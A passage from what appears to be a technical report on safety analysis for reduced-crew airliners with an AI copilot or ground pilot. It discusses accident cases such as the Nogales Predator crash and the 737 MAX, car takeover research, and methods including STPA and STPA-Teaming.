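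A human can also cause delay by being busy. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, model one remote pilot making radio calls for several air taxis. In the experiment behind the model, a call took about 14.6 seconds on average when a pilot had four aircraft. If calls arise at random and their lengths vary in the way the model assumes, the average wait before the pilot can start one is

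call length × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of time the pilot is busy. A pilot who is busy 40 percent of the time starts a call after about 10 seconds. At 70 percent the wait is 34 seconds, and at 90 percent it is over two minutes. Saephan and Sadler cite research in which performance fell when pilots were busy less than 40 percent or more than 70 percent of the time, so an airline would have to avoid boredom as well as overload.

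Emergencies occupy a ground pilot for much longer than radio calls do. Suppose a centre supports 100 aircraft, and each needs a dedicated pilot for 45 minutes once every 500 flight hours (invented figures). With one stand-by pilot, that pilot would already be busy in about 13 percent of emergencies. A second stand-by pilot would cut this to about 1 percent. These estimates assume emergencies are unrelated, but if a storm closed a large airport, a dozen aircraft could need help at once. A centre staffed for the average day would leave most of them without it.

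### Who else could take control

An attacker could exploit the link that lets a ground pilot fly an airliner. One participant in the DLR trial mentioned the danger of a hostile takeover through the ground station, and Martins and colleagues recommend several stable connections in response. Extra connections help if an attacker jams one, but they don't stop someone who has broken into the station and can send commands with valid credentials.

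The pilot aboard could have a switch that cuts off control from the ground. This would protect against an intruder but also let a suicidal pilot shut out the people trying to save the flight. If the ground could override the switch, so could an intruder with the ground's credentials. One compromise would be to require two people at separate sites to approve an override, and to let them order only an automatic landing at an airport from a list stored on board. An intruder would then have to breach both sites and could do less damage.

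It is already technically possible to control an aircraft remotely from more than one place. Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (October 2026) reported that Airbus and its partners had controlled an uncrewed helicopter from geographically separated locations. This was a company press release about a military cargo aircraft, and a passenger airliner would have to meet much stricter standards.

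### The Predator near Nogales

A hand-off on the ground can go wrong even when the same person is flying before and after it. At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, an uncrewed Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the causes in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

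The pilot sat in a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the second. If the first failed, the pilot could fly from the second. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* attributes trouble before takeoff to difficulty establishing a link between the aircraft and the first console.

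Each console had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve and moving it to the middle closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the iris setting.

During the flight the first console froze. The pilot didn't use the checklist, which required matching the second console's levers to the first's before switching. When the second console took control, its lever was still in the middle. That position cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

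The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The second console's main display wasn't showing engine data. Another screen listed several warnings without ranking them, and the station used the same tone for every fault. The pilot couldn't tell whether the second console had frozen too. It hadn't, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if they had found the cause quickly.

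Instead, the pilot sent the aircraft to its lost-link route, a programmed path to follow until the station regained contact. The default controller started flying the route, but it couldn't reopen the fuel valve or restart the engine. The aircraft glided down until terrain blocked the direct radio link. To save battery power, it had already switched off its satellite link and its transponder, the device that reports its identity and height to air traffic controllers.

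The NTSB blamed the skipped checklist and the absence of a required flight instructor, and listed the repeated console failures among the contributing factors. But the design also meant that a single omission could stop the engine. The engine of a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had stopped the same way in July 2004, although that crew restarted it. After the Nogales crash, there was a proposal to block any transfer of control while the consoles' levers were in different positions.

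Such a block would have prevented this accident, but it could also delay a transfer that the pilot urgently needed. It might be better for the aircraft to keep its existing fuel setting until the new controller deliberately changes it. Likewise, when a ground copilot or an AI takes control, the aircraft should keep following its existing commands until the new controller gives a new one.

The lost-link route had other weaknesses. If nobody restored the link, the aircraft would circle until it ran out of fuel and then crash somewhere along the route. Pilots didn't fully understand where the aircraft would go, and the operator had changed some routes without telling air traffic control. An airliner's default controller would need to land it on a runway.

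### Takeover requests in cars

Researchers have measured hand-offs from machine to human most often in cars. A takeover request is a signal, usually a sound, light or vibration, for the driver to resume driving. In most experiments, the driver sits in a simulator reading or playing a game until the car meets an obstacle or the end of the lane markings. Takeover time is the time from the request until the driver brakes, steers or switches the automation off.

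UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, made the takeover request a legal requirement for cars with automated lane keeping, which drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. The regulation initially limited automated driving to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond, the request must intensify within four seconds. The car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down in its lane and stops with its hazard lights on. It may begin the manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure.

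At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the usual upper limit for the manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. For an event the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. The regulation also requires the system to confirm that the driver is paying attention before a hand on the wheel can end the request, much like the readiness check in a cockpit hand-off.

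Ten seconds looks generous compared with the time an average driver takes to resume control. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

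But some drivers are much slower than the mean. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over with no urgency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of the slow ones were probably just taking their time, so this doesn't show that they would have needed 26 seconds in an emergency. Still, a ten-second limit is long enough for some people at their natural pace and too short for others.

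Drivers who take over quickly can also do it poorly. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but they braked more and checked their mirrors less. Takeover time measures when a driver starts to act, not whether the driver has understood the traffic.

Robotaxis may have no driver in the car to take over. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a hand-off to a remote driver in which the car starts its minimum-risk manoeuvre while requesting help. The remote driver assesses the situation and takes over once the car is in a safe state. The car can still intervene if a command is dangerous, and it must notify the remote driver when it can drive itself again.

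### What carries over to aircraft

The evidence from cars supports the earlier advice on cockpit hand-offs, which was to enter the fallback state at once, allow for slow responders and check that the new controller is ready.

Takeover times from cars don't carry over to ground pilots. A driver is already in the seat, facing the road, and often needs only to brake or steer round something. A ground pilot has to identify the aircraft, learn its position, faults and clearance, and choose an airport. In the simulator study described earlier, airline pilots took about 43 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed, even though they were already at the controls. But pilots are professionals who can practise takeovers regularly, and in cruise they often have minutes to respond rather than the seconds a driver has.

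The biggest difference between cars and aircraft is that a car can stop, which gives a remote operator time to work out what to do, while an aircraft can wait only as long as its fuel allows. The motorway rule about foreseeable events can be adapted to require an aircraft to ask a ground pilot to take control while it can still reach safety alone. If an airliner has 90 minutes of usable fuel above its reserve and the nearest runway where it can land automatically is 60 minutes away, it can wait at most 30 minutes for an answer. After that it must head for the runway, whether or not anyone has taken control.

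## Finding hazards when no part has failed

The Predator's second console worked as designed when it cut off the fuel near Nogales, because it responded to the position of its lever. The two standard methods of aircraft safety analysis begin by listing what can break, so they are poorly suited to finding hazards in which every part works. A reduced crew adds many more of these hazards, because the pilot and the AI can each do their job correctly while misunderstanding what the other is doing.

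### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. For the event "no valid airspeed" on an aircraft with three probes, the analyst joins the three probe failures with an AND, since all three must fail. If ice blocks each probe on one flight in 1,000 (the numbers here are invented) and the blockages are independent, all three fail on one flight in a billion. But a cloud of ice crystals can block all three together, so the analyst adds that cause with an OR. If it happens on one flight in 100,000, the event is about 10,000 times more likely than it would be from independent blockages alone.

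Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, the causes, and the effects on the whole system. The analyst might write that ice blocks an airspeed probe, the speed reading becomes false and the autopilot disconnects. Analysts often rank the entries. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) scores severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three scores, for a maximum of 125.

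Both methods work well for hardware that wears out or breaks. In a handbook for safety analysts, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that the methods work less well for systems full of software because they rely on studying the parts separately. Studying them separately is reasonable only if each part behaves the same alone as with the others and there are no feedback loops between them. A pilot and an AI copilot keep reacting to each other, so they meet neither condition.

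One of the handbook's examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers therefore stayed shut, because the aircraft was designed to prevent them from opening in flight. The pilots expected the reversers to open as they always had, and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment. Fault trees can include human errors, so an analyst could have drawn one for this accident, but someone would first have had to think of this combination of events, which a list of broken parts would not have suggested.

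### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX crews

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents began with a failed part. On both flights, the left-hand sensor for angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, gave readings that were far too high. The aircraft could still fly with a bad sensor, but the failure led to a crash because of how the software, alarms and pilots then interacted.

The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack read too high, even if only one sensor gave that reading. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, this happened more than 20 times in about six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.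 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing's safety assessment relied on assumptions about pilots. Engineers rate each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as "major". It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, could counter it with the normal controls, would immediately trim away the extra control-column force, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

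Boeing had checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the tail directly instead of simulating a bad sensor, so the pilots faced one clear problem. On the real flights, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew carried out three checklists, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also seem to have switched it off, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

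Comparing two safety limits shows how much depended on the crew. A "major" failure may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. If a failure occurs at the first limit and causes a crash whenever the crew responds wrongly, it meets the second limit only if crews respond wrongly no more than once in 10,000 times. Two of the three flights that the NTSB examined crashed. That is too few flights to estimate an error rate, but enough to rule out one in 10,000 for practical purposes.

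The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could set off, and that the FAA develop tools for testing assumptions about pilots. Some of this has happened. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's web page *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a method for predicting crew errors, dated December 2024, and one for choosing representative test pilots, dated December 2025. But according to FAA (2024), the agency's human factors advisers still saw an "urgent need" for research into how alerts should guide crews. Writing "the pilot takes control within ten seconds" into the safety assessment of an AI copilot means making the same kind of assumption Boeing made, but with only one pilot to rely on.

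### STPA: from losses to a control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, human or machine, gives commands and receives feedback. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) divides the work into four steps. The invented example below applies them to the blocked airspeed probes, with an AI copilot flying and a lone pilot monitoring. It covers only a small part of what a real analysis would.

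Step 1 is to name the losses and hazards. The losses here are deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. This example needs only two: flying at an unsafe speed or angle, and coming too close to the ground or another aircraft. Blocked probes don't belong on the list because they are a possible cause of these hazards.

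Step 2 is to draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what each controller can find out. The table gives the main connections.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Clears the pilot to a height or route | The pilot's replies; radar |
| Pilot | Accepts, refuses or takes control; steers when in control | Instruments, alarms, and the AI's messages |
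| AI copilot | Offers control; steers when in control | Sensor data; the pilot's words, button presses and gaze |
| Flight control computers | Move the control surfaces and set engine power | Surface positions and engine readings |

Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the situation. A pilot's process model consists of beliefs, while an AI's consists of the values its software has stored or calculated. Below, "believes" is shorthand for an AI having such values.

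The table already shows some gaps. The pilot can't know which speed readings the AI has rejected unless the AI displays them. The AI can detect that the pilot is looking down, but may not be able to tell whether the pilot is reading or dozing. The air traffic controller doesn't know whether the pilot or the AI is flying.

### Unsafe control actions and how they could happen

In step 3, the analyst checks each command for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is not given when it is needed, it is given when it is dangerous, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Here the command is the AI's offer of control.

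| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI makes no offer although it can't keep the aircraft stable much longer | Unsafe speed or angle |
| Given when dangerous | The AI offers control and reports a dangerously low speed when the real speed is normal | Unsafe speed; too close to other aircraft |
| Wrong time | The AI offers control before it has set a safe pitch and power | Unsafe speed |
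| Stopped too soon | The AI withdraws the offer just as the pilot accepts it | Unsafe angle; too close to other aircraft |

Step 4 is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Much of this work is finding wrong beliefs. In his own example, Stoll used an extension of STPA for human operators to list flaws in a safety pilot's mental model that could lead to each unsafe action. The designer then writes a requirement to prevent the scenario or limit the harm.

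The AI might fail to offer control because it has classified the pilot as unfit. Suppose the pilot is reading a checklist on their lap, and the drowsiness camera registers the lowered eyelids as sleep. The AI keeps flying without alerting the pilot, while rough air makes its fixed settings less and less suitable. The AI may delay transferring control when the pilot's fitness is in doubt, but it must never delay announcing the fault or offering control, because a pilot who is awake will answer.

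The false speed report could come from a majority vote. Two of the three probes ice up in the same way and give the same low reading, so the AI rejects the correct reading from the third. The pilot believes the report, takes control, lowers the nose and adds power, and the aircraft dives through other traffic at excessive speed. To prevent this, the AI must check any speed it reports against data that ice on the probes can't affect, such as pitch, power and satellite data. If the speed conflicts with that data, the AI must report the airspeed as unreliable.

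In the mistimed offer, the pilot wrongly believes the aircraft is stable, because training has taught them that the AI always stabilises it before offering control. This time the AI offers control as soon as the readings disagree, while engine power is still too low. The pilot accepts, leaves the settings alone and turns to the checklist, and the aircraft slows towards a stall. The AI must therefore set a safe pitch and power before offering control, and state both in the offer. If it can't, the offer must begin with a warning that the aircraft is not stable.

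If the speed readings agree again for a few seconds, the AI could treat the fault as over, withdraw its offer of control too soon and resume its planned climb. If the pilot says "I have control" in the same second, they will believe they are flying, and the pilot and the AI will follow different plans. The AI must therefore announce a withdrawal and wait for the pilot to acknowledge it. Until then, the pilot's acceptance still counts.

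A correct offer can also fail to reach the pilot, for instance if a stall alarm drowns out the AI's voice. The offer therefore needs a visual or vibrating signal as well.

The iced probes are the only broken parts in these scenarios. An FMEA might have identified the false speed report, which starts with a probe, but it would be much less likely to identify the missing offer, because the camera and hand-off system are working and the pilot is attentive.

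### Two analyses of reduced crews

Schmid and Stanton used STPA to study incapacitation and deliberate harm in an airliner with one pilot aboard and a copilot on the ground. They worked out how this arrangement would have changed four real flights on which a pilot became incapacitated and two on which a pilot tried to crash. The two deliberate cases were Germanwings and Japan Airlines flight 350. On flight 350's final approach, the captain disconnected the autopilot, reduced the engines to idle or reverse, and pushed the controls forward. The first officer pulled back, but the aircraft came down in Tokyo Bay short of the runway. Most of the passengers survived.

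The analysis led to a design with two levels of alert. A suspicious reading from the pilot's health monitor, or a suspicious entry into the aircraft's systems, would connect the ground copilot as pilot monitoring. Clear evidence that the pilot was incapacitated or no longer in control of the flight would lock out the cockpit controls and transfer control to the ground for the landing. The design also needs a backup ground station in case of fire or attack.

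In theory, this would have prevented both deliberate crashes. But it depends on telling a strange action from a dangerous one. On the flight before the crash, the Germanwings copilot briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet. The airline pilot who reviewed the analysis said that even a human colleague would have found this hard to interpret. Under the two-grade design, the ground copilot would have joined the flight, and the pilot could have said everything was under control. Schmid and Stanton suggest considering how long a dangerous setting lasts, along with other signs, but give no threshold.

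The health monitors studied could measure signals such as heart rate or mental workload, but nobody had shown how to infer from these whether a pilot could still fly. Only one pilot reviewed the analysis, and no simulator trial had tested its predictions.

Revell and colleagues examined a rapid loss of cabin pressure, again with one pilot aboard and another on the ground. They held three workshops, each with a different experienced pilot. They found that today's two-pilot crew has 11 control actions that could go wrong in 78 ways. The ground copilot added eight control actions and 54 ways for them to go wrong, an increase of about 70 percent. The new arrangement therefore has more to design and check, but this doesn't mean it is 70 percent more dangerous, because the count doesn't measure how likely each problem is.

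Several of the resulting requirements would also help present-day crews. For example, the aircraft could send an automatic distress call and repeat it until air traffic control acknowledges it. An electronic checklist could prompt pilots who skip a step or take too long. If the copilot were on the ground, the checklist would show the same progress there. Revell and colleagues also propose a safety supervisor in the ground station, who could take over a ground copilot's routine flights or manage the emergency. They expected a busy ground copilot to be the most likely source of trouble, because the pressure might fail while that person was helping other aircraft take off or land.

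To show the benefit of a ground copilot, the researchers replayed the Helios accident, in which the crew mistook the cabin pressure warning for a different one and then lost consciousness. A colleague on the ground would have received the same warning and could have offered help. But the analysis left out some of the main differences between a ground copilot and one in the next seat by assuming a perfect data link with no delay, ground controls identical to those in the cockpit, and no communication problems caused by distance. The researchers also left hazards involving several controllers for later work.

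### Two alternatives to STPA

Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from how people normally do the work. The analyst describes each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, time limits and controls, and then looks at how ordinary variations could combine. For the function "accept control", the input is the AI's offer, a precondition is that the pilot knows the pitch and power, and the resources include a free hand. The AI's briefing might run slightly long when a radio call comes slightly early. Either would be harmless alone, but together they could make the pilot accept control too late.

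Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), developed by Neville Stanton and colleagues, describes a team as three linked networks: the tasks, the people and machines that communicate, and the information they use. Analysts can remove a connection and see what depended on it. For example, if the AI has detected a false airspeed reading but its display link to the pilot fails, the pilot lacks information needed to choose a power setting.

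STPA has an advantage for a new reduced-crew design because each unsafe control action leads directly to a requirement. FRAM is more useful once there are real crews to observe, because it needs a good account of everyday work. EAST suits questions about who knows what, which matter most when the crew is split between the aircraft and the ground.

### Objections to STPA and what comparisons have found

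Regulators set numerical limits on dangerous failures, but STPA produces no probabilities to compare with those limits. Sulaman and colleagues note that it also has no step for setting priorities, so a team with 132 unsafe control actions has to decide which to deal with first.

Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people don't behave randomly. This is a good argument about software, since a design error produces the same result whenever the same circumstances arise. It is weaker for people, because researchers can measure how long pilots take to react and how often they make a particular mistake, and a designer can put those figures into a fault tree. STPA and fault trees therefore complement each other. An analyst can use STPA to identify that a pilot might accept control of an unstable aircraft, measure how often pilots do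 so in a simulator trial, and use a fault tree to combine that rate with the rate of probe failures.

Another objection is that STPA's results depend on the analyst. Supporters can answer that a fault tree also depends on its author's imagination, and that STPA's four types of unsafe action give analysts systematic prompts. But the prompts apply only to commands that someone has included in the control structure.

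Sulaman and colleagues compared two analyses of a car's collision avoidance system, one by an analyst using FMEA and the other by an analyst using STPA. The FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22. Eleven hazards appeared only in the STPA list and eight only in the FMEA list. (Two STPA hazards each covered two from the FMEA list.) The hazards found only by FMEA included failures to switch from automatic to manual braking and back, each with a risk score of 80 out of 125. These are hand-offs between a machine and a human, the kind of problem a reduced-crew designer would use STPA to find. Because only one analyst used each method, we can't tell whether these hazards were missed because of the method or the analyst.

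This result also contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods did and more, at much lower cost. They add that in some comparisons the analysts did not know about a past accident, and only STPA found its cause. That would be strong evidence, but their handbook gives no details and refers readers to workshop presentations, and Leveson invented the method.

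In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested all three methods with 21 students in three groups. Each group used a different method on each of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all safety requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
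| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest. It still produced about 10 percent more per minute than FMEA. The shares in the first row add up to 100 percent, so they seem to show how the total was divided among the methods. They don't show what proportion of the real dangers each method caught. The students were also beginners in safety analysis, and experts might do better with a method they have used for years.

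Lecture slides by Kim describe how two people spent three months applying STPA to a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analyses. The pair found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months. A second analysis with any method might have found some of them, but probably not as many.

None of these studies can show that an STPA is complete, nor can any other method of hazard analysis be proven complete. An analyst can check that every command in the control structure has been considered under all four types, but not that the structure includes every command or that the scenarios include every wrong belief. Reviewers can reduce the risk of omissions by having a second team draw the structure independently and by comparing the analysis with an FMEA of the same system. Basic STPA also considers commands mostly one at a time, so it can miss cases where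 a pilot and an AI each give a command that is safe alone but dangerous in combination. An extension called STPA-Teaming addresses this problem.

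## Finding unsafe combinations of actions in a human–AI crew

Suppose an airliner in cruise is flying 40 knots above its lowest safe speed when it enters rough air. The pilot reduces engine power to slow to the recommended speed for turbulence, which will cost 25 knots. At the same moment the AI copilot raises the nose to climb into smoother air, which will also cost 25 knots unless somebody adds power. Either action alone would leave a margin of 15 knots, but together they take the aircraft 10 knots below the minimum. (The numbers are invented.)

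An analyst using basic STPA would have to think of this combination unprompted. STPA-Teaming, also from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), adds the other controller's actions to the list to check. Kopeikin designed it to find gaps, where no controller gives a command that the aircraft needs, and overlaps, where two controllers give it at once (*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, 2024). It also covers faulty transfers of authority and cases where the wrong controller has authority.

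### Nine ways in which controllers work together

Kopeikin and colleagues identified nine "collaborative control dynamics", patterns that appear when several controllers run one process. The cockpit examples below are invented.

| Dynamic | What it means | Example with an AI copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The controllers keep their pictures of the situation consistent | Pilot and AI have the same cleared altitude |
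| Lateral coordination | Controllers arrange their actions directly with each other, without a superior | Pilot and AI settle who will work through the checklist |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies part of what another needs to do its task | The pilot flies by hand while the AI calls out the height |
| Shared authority | More than one controller may give the same command | Either can turn the aircraft |
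| Transfer of authority | The right to give a command passes from one controller to another | The AI hands the flying to the pilot |
| Dynamic authority | Who may give which commands depends on the circumstances | The AI may start a descent only if the cabin loses pressure |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | A ground copilot takes command from a sick captain |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | The resting pilot returns |
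| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers come and go | The data link drops out |

When a pilot and an AI share authority over a command, either can rescue the aircraft if the other fails to act, as today's two pilots can. The design then needs a rule for what happens when both act and a way to ensure that they don't both hold back. If the pilot controls the heading and the AI controls the speed, they aren't sharing authority, because only one of them can give each command.

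A transfer of authority can go wrong even if the arrangements before and after it are sound, so the analyst has to examine the transfer itself.

In Kopeikin and colleagues' general model, each controller has a picture of the aircraft, its surroundings and the other controllers, and cognitive alignment involves all three. The pilot who reduced power in rough air was right about the speed, the power and the weather, but wrong about what the AI would do next. A message such as "climbing in five seconds" would have helped, but better speed and power displays would not have.

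Kopeikin and colleagues examined 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems to see how common the nine dynamics are. Some systems were in service, including formation flying, drone light shows and automatic ground collision avoidance. Others were proposed, such as drone swarms and a ground station that assists a single pilot. Designers were using or planning to use all nine dynamics, and the proposed systems had more of them on average than those in service.

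Neogi and colleagues warn that their sample doesn't represent aerospace as a whole, because most of the examples came up while they were reviewing research on teamwork. Ambitious ideas are also easier to propose than to build, so some of the proposals may get simpler before they are put in an aircraft. Even so, safety analysts have had less practice with the more complicated interactions that a reduced crew would need.

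### Counting the combinations

STPA-Teaming lists combinations of commands systematically. In the turbulence example there are two controllers, the pilot and the AI, and two actions, reducing power and starting a climb. Each controller either gives or doesn't give each action, so the number of combinations is

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁴ = 16.

For each of the 16 combinations, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous. In one, the pilot only reduces power and the AI only starts a climb. This would be dangerous when the aircraft is less than 50 knots above its lowest safe speed and nobody adds power.

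The analyst then considers timing. The method lists eight orderings, in each of which one controller starts or ends one action before the other controller starts or ends the other action. There are eight because each controller's event can be a start or an end, and the two actions can be assigned to the controllers in two ways. For example, it might be safe for the AI to start climbing after the pilot has finished slowing down and restored power, but dangerous a few seconds earlier.

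### One descent, two controllers

The simplest case is a single command that both controllers can give. Suppose another aircraft is climbing towards the airliner, and either the pilot or the AI has to command a descent. There are four combinations: neither commands it, only the pilot does, only the AI does, or both do. If control passes from the AI to the pilot during the descent, the AI can stop commanding it too early or too late. The table gives an invented cause and a requirement for each dangerous case.

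| What happens | Danger | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: neither descends | The airliner stays in the other aircraft's path | The display reads "Descend". The pilot takes this to mean that the AI is descending, but it is an instruction to the pilot | The message must name who will fly the descent, and the AI must start it if nobody has done so within three seconds |
| Overlap: both descend | The airliner descends twice as fast as necessary, towards a third aircraft below | The flight computers add the two commands together | The computers must follow one commanded rate of descent and never add two |
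| Gap during transfer: the AI stops before the pilot starts | The airliner levels off in the other aircraft's path | The software treats the words "I have control" as the moment the pilot starts flying | The AI must keep descending until the pilot moves the stick |
| Overlap during transfer: the pilot starts before the AI stops | The pilot tries to level off above the third aircraft while the AI still pushes the nose down | The AI's command ends only after a spoken exchange that takes several seconds | The pilot's first movement of the stick must end the AI's command |

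The last two requirements fit together because both transfer control when the stick moves. But they also mean that if the pilot knocks the stick while reaching for a checklist, the AI stops descending and nobody takes over. The designer could require a firm push lasting half a second, but the pilot's and AI's inputs would then overlap for half a second in a real takeover. An alarm that sounds if no further input follows could catch the remaining accidental pushes. A designer who fixed each case separately would have missed this trade-off.

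The single switch in the earlier hand-off design prevents the overlaps from reaching the control surfaces. It does not address the first gap, in which the switch is in a valid position but the selected controller isn't acting.

The two remaining combinations, in which only the pilot or only the AI descends, may be unsafe even though they look safe. If the AI descends alone just after an air traffic controller has told the pilot to climb, the pilot is responsible for a manoeuvre that contradicts the instruction. The AI therefore has to tell the pilot immediately that it is descending and why, so that the pilot can tell the controller.

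To find causes, Kopeikin and colleagues first ask what each controller could have been thinking or calculating when the combination occurred. They then look for reasons within each controller, such as a heavy workload or the wrong mode. Next they examine the collaborative dynamics, and finally they check the feedback and the equipment, much as in basic STPA. For the first gap, a busy pilot is a reason within one controller. The ambiguous message is a failure of cognitive alignment, and it matters because authority is shared. An analyst who stopped at the busy pilot might recommend more training and leave the message unchanged.

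### Keeping the list manageable

The number of combinations grows quickly. If *n* controllers can each give *m* actions, there are 2 to the power of *n* × *m* combinations. Adding a ground copilot as a third controller and considering five actions gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768 combinations, before considering timing, which is too many to review by hand.

Kopeikin's solution is abstraction, which means leaving out detail at first and restoring it only where it matters. In this example, the analyst would first ask what the crew as a whole does, ignoring who does it. Five actions give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Suppose four of them are dangerous, and in each of these the crew gives two actions and withholds three. Each action given could come from any one, any two or all three controllers, which makes seven possibilities, so each dangerous combination expands into 7 × 7 = 49 detailed ones. The analyst would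 review 32 + 4 × 49 = 228 combinations instead of 32,768. Software can generate part of the list, but people still have to judge which combinations are dangerous.

The shortcut can hide some dangers. An analyst might not expand "the crew descends" because it looks like the right response to the climbing aircraft, and would then miss the case in which both controllers descend at once. According to Neogi and colleagues, working through the nine dynamics can expose unsafe combinations that abstraction would remove. As a precaution, analysts can expand every combination that includes a command with shared authority, even if it looks safe for the crew as a whole.

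### What the method has found

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a case study in which the pilot of a crewed aircraft shared the tasks of a mission with uncrewed aircraft. The analysis found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not found. *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (Robertson, 2019) describes one military version of this kind of teaming, an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force Research Laboratory hopes will fly as a fighter pilot's wingman.

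Earlier work by Kopeikin, Leveson and a colleague gives an example of the problems such teams can have. Software managing a fleet of uncrewed aircraft proposes a plan, which a human operator must approve. The software keeps improving the plan, and each new version needs a new review. The operator never finishes reviewing, so approval comes too late for the plan to work. An AI copilot that kept refining its choice of diversion airport could delay a captain's approval in the same way.

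The case study is encouraging but doesn't show how much better STPA-Teaming is than basic STPA. The method's inventor did the analysis, and a second look at any system tends to find something new. In a fairer test, two independent teams would analyze the same system for the same amount of time, one using basic STPA and the other STPA-Teaming.

Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) applied the method to aircraft that exchange data by laser. Both aircraft must keep their beams precisely pointed while they manoeuvre, so one can break the link by turning at the wrong moment even if its equipment works perfectly. Bishop found that poor coordination, as well as failed components, could break the link. The system was another early concept, and the thesis also came from Leveson's group.

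### Looking for missing coordination instead

STPA-Coordination, an older extension, starts from what controllers need to work together. Kip Johnson, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), lists nine elements of coordination (different from Kopeikin's nine dynamics), including clear authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. The analyst asks which of these elements could be missing or flawed, and what unsafe command might result. In the descent example, the analyst would work from the ambiguous message to the gap, the reverse of the order in STPA-Teaming.

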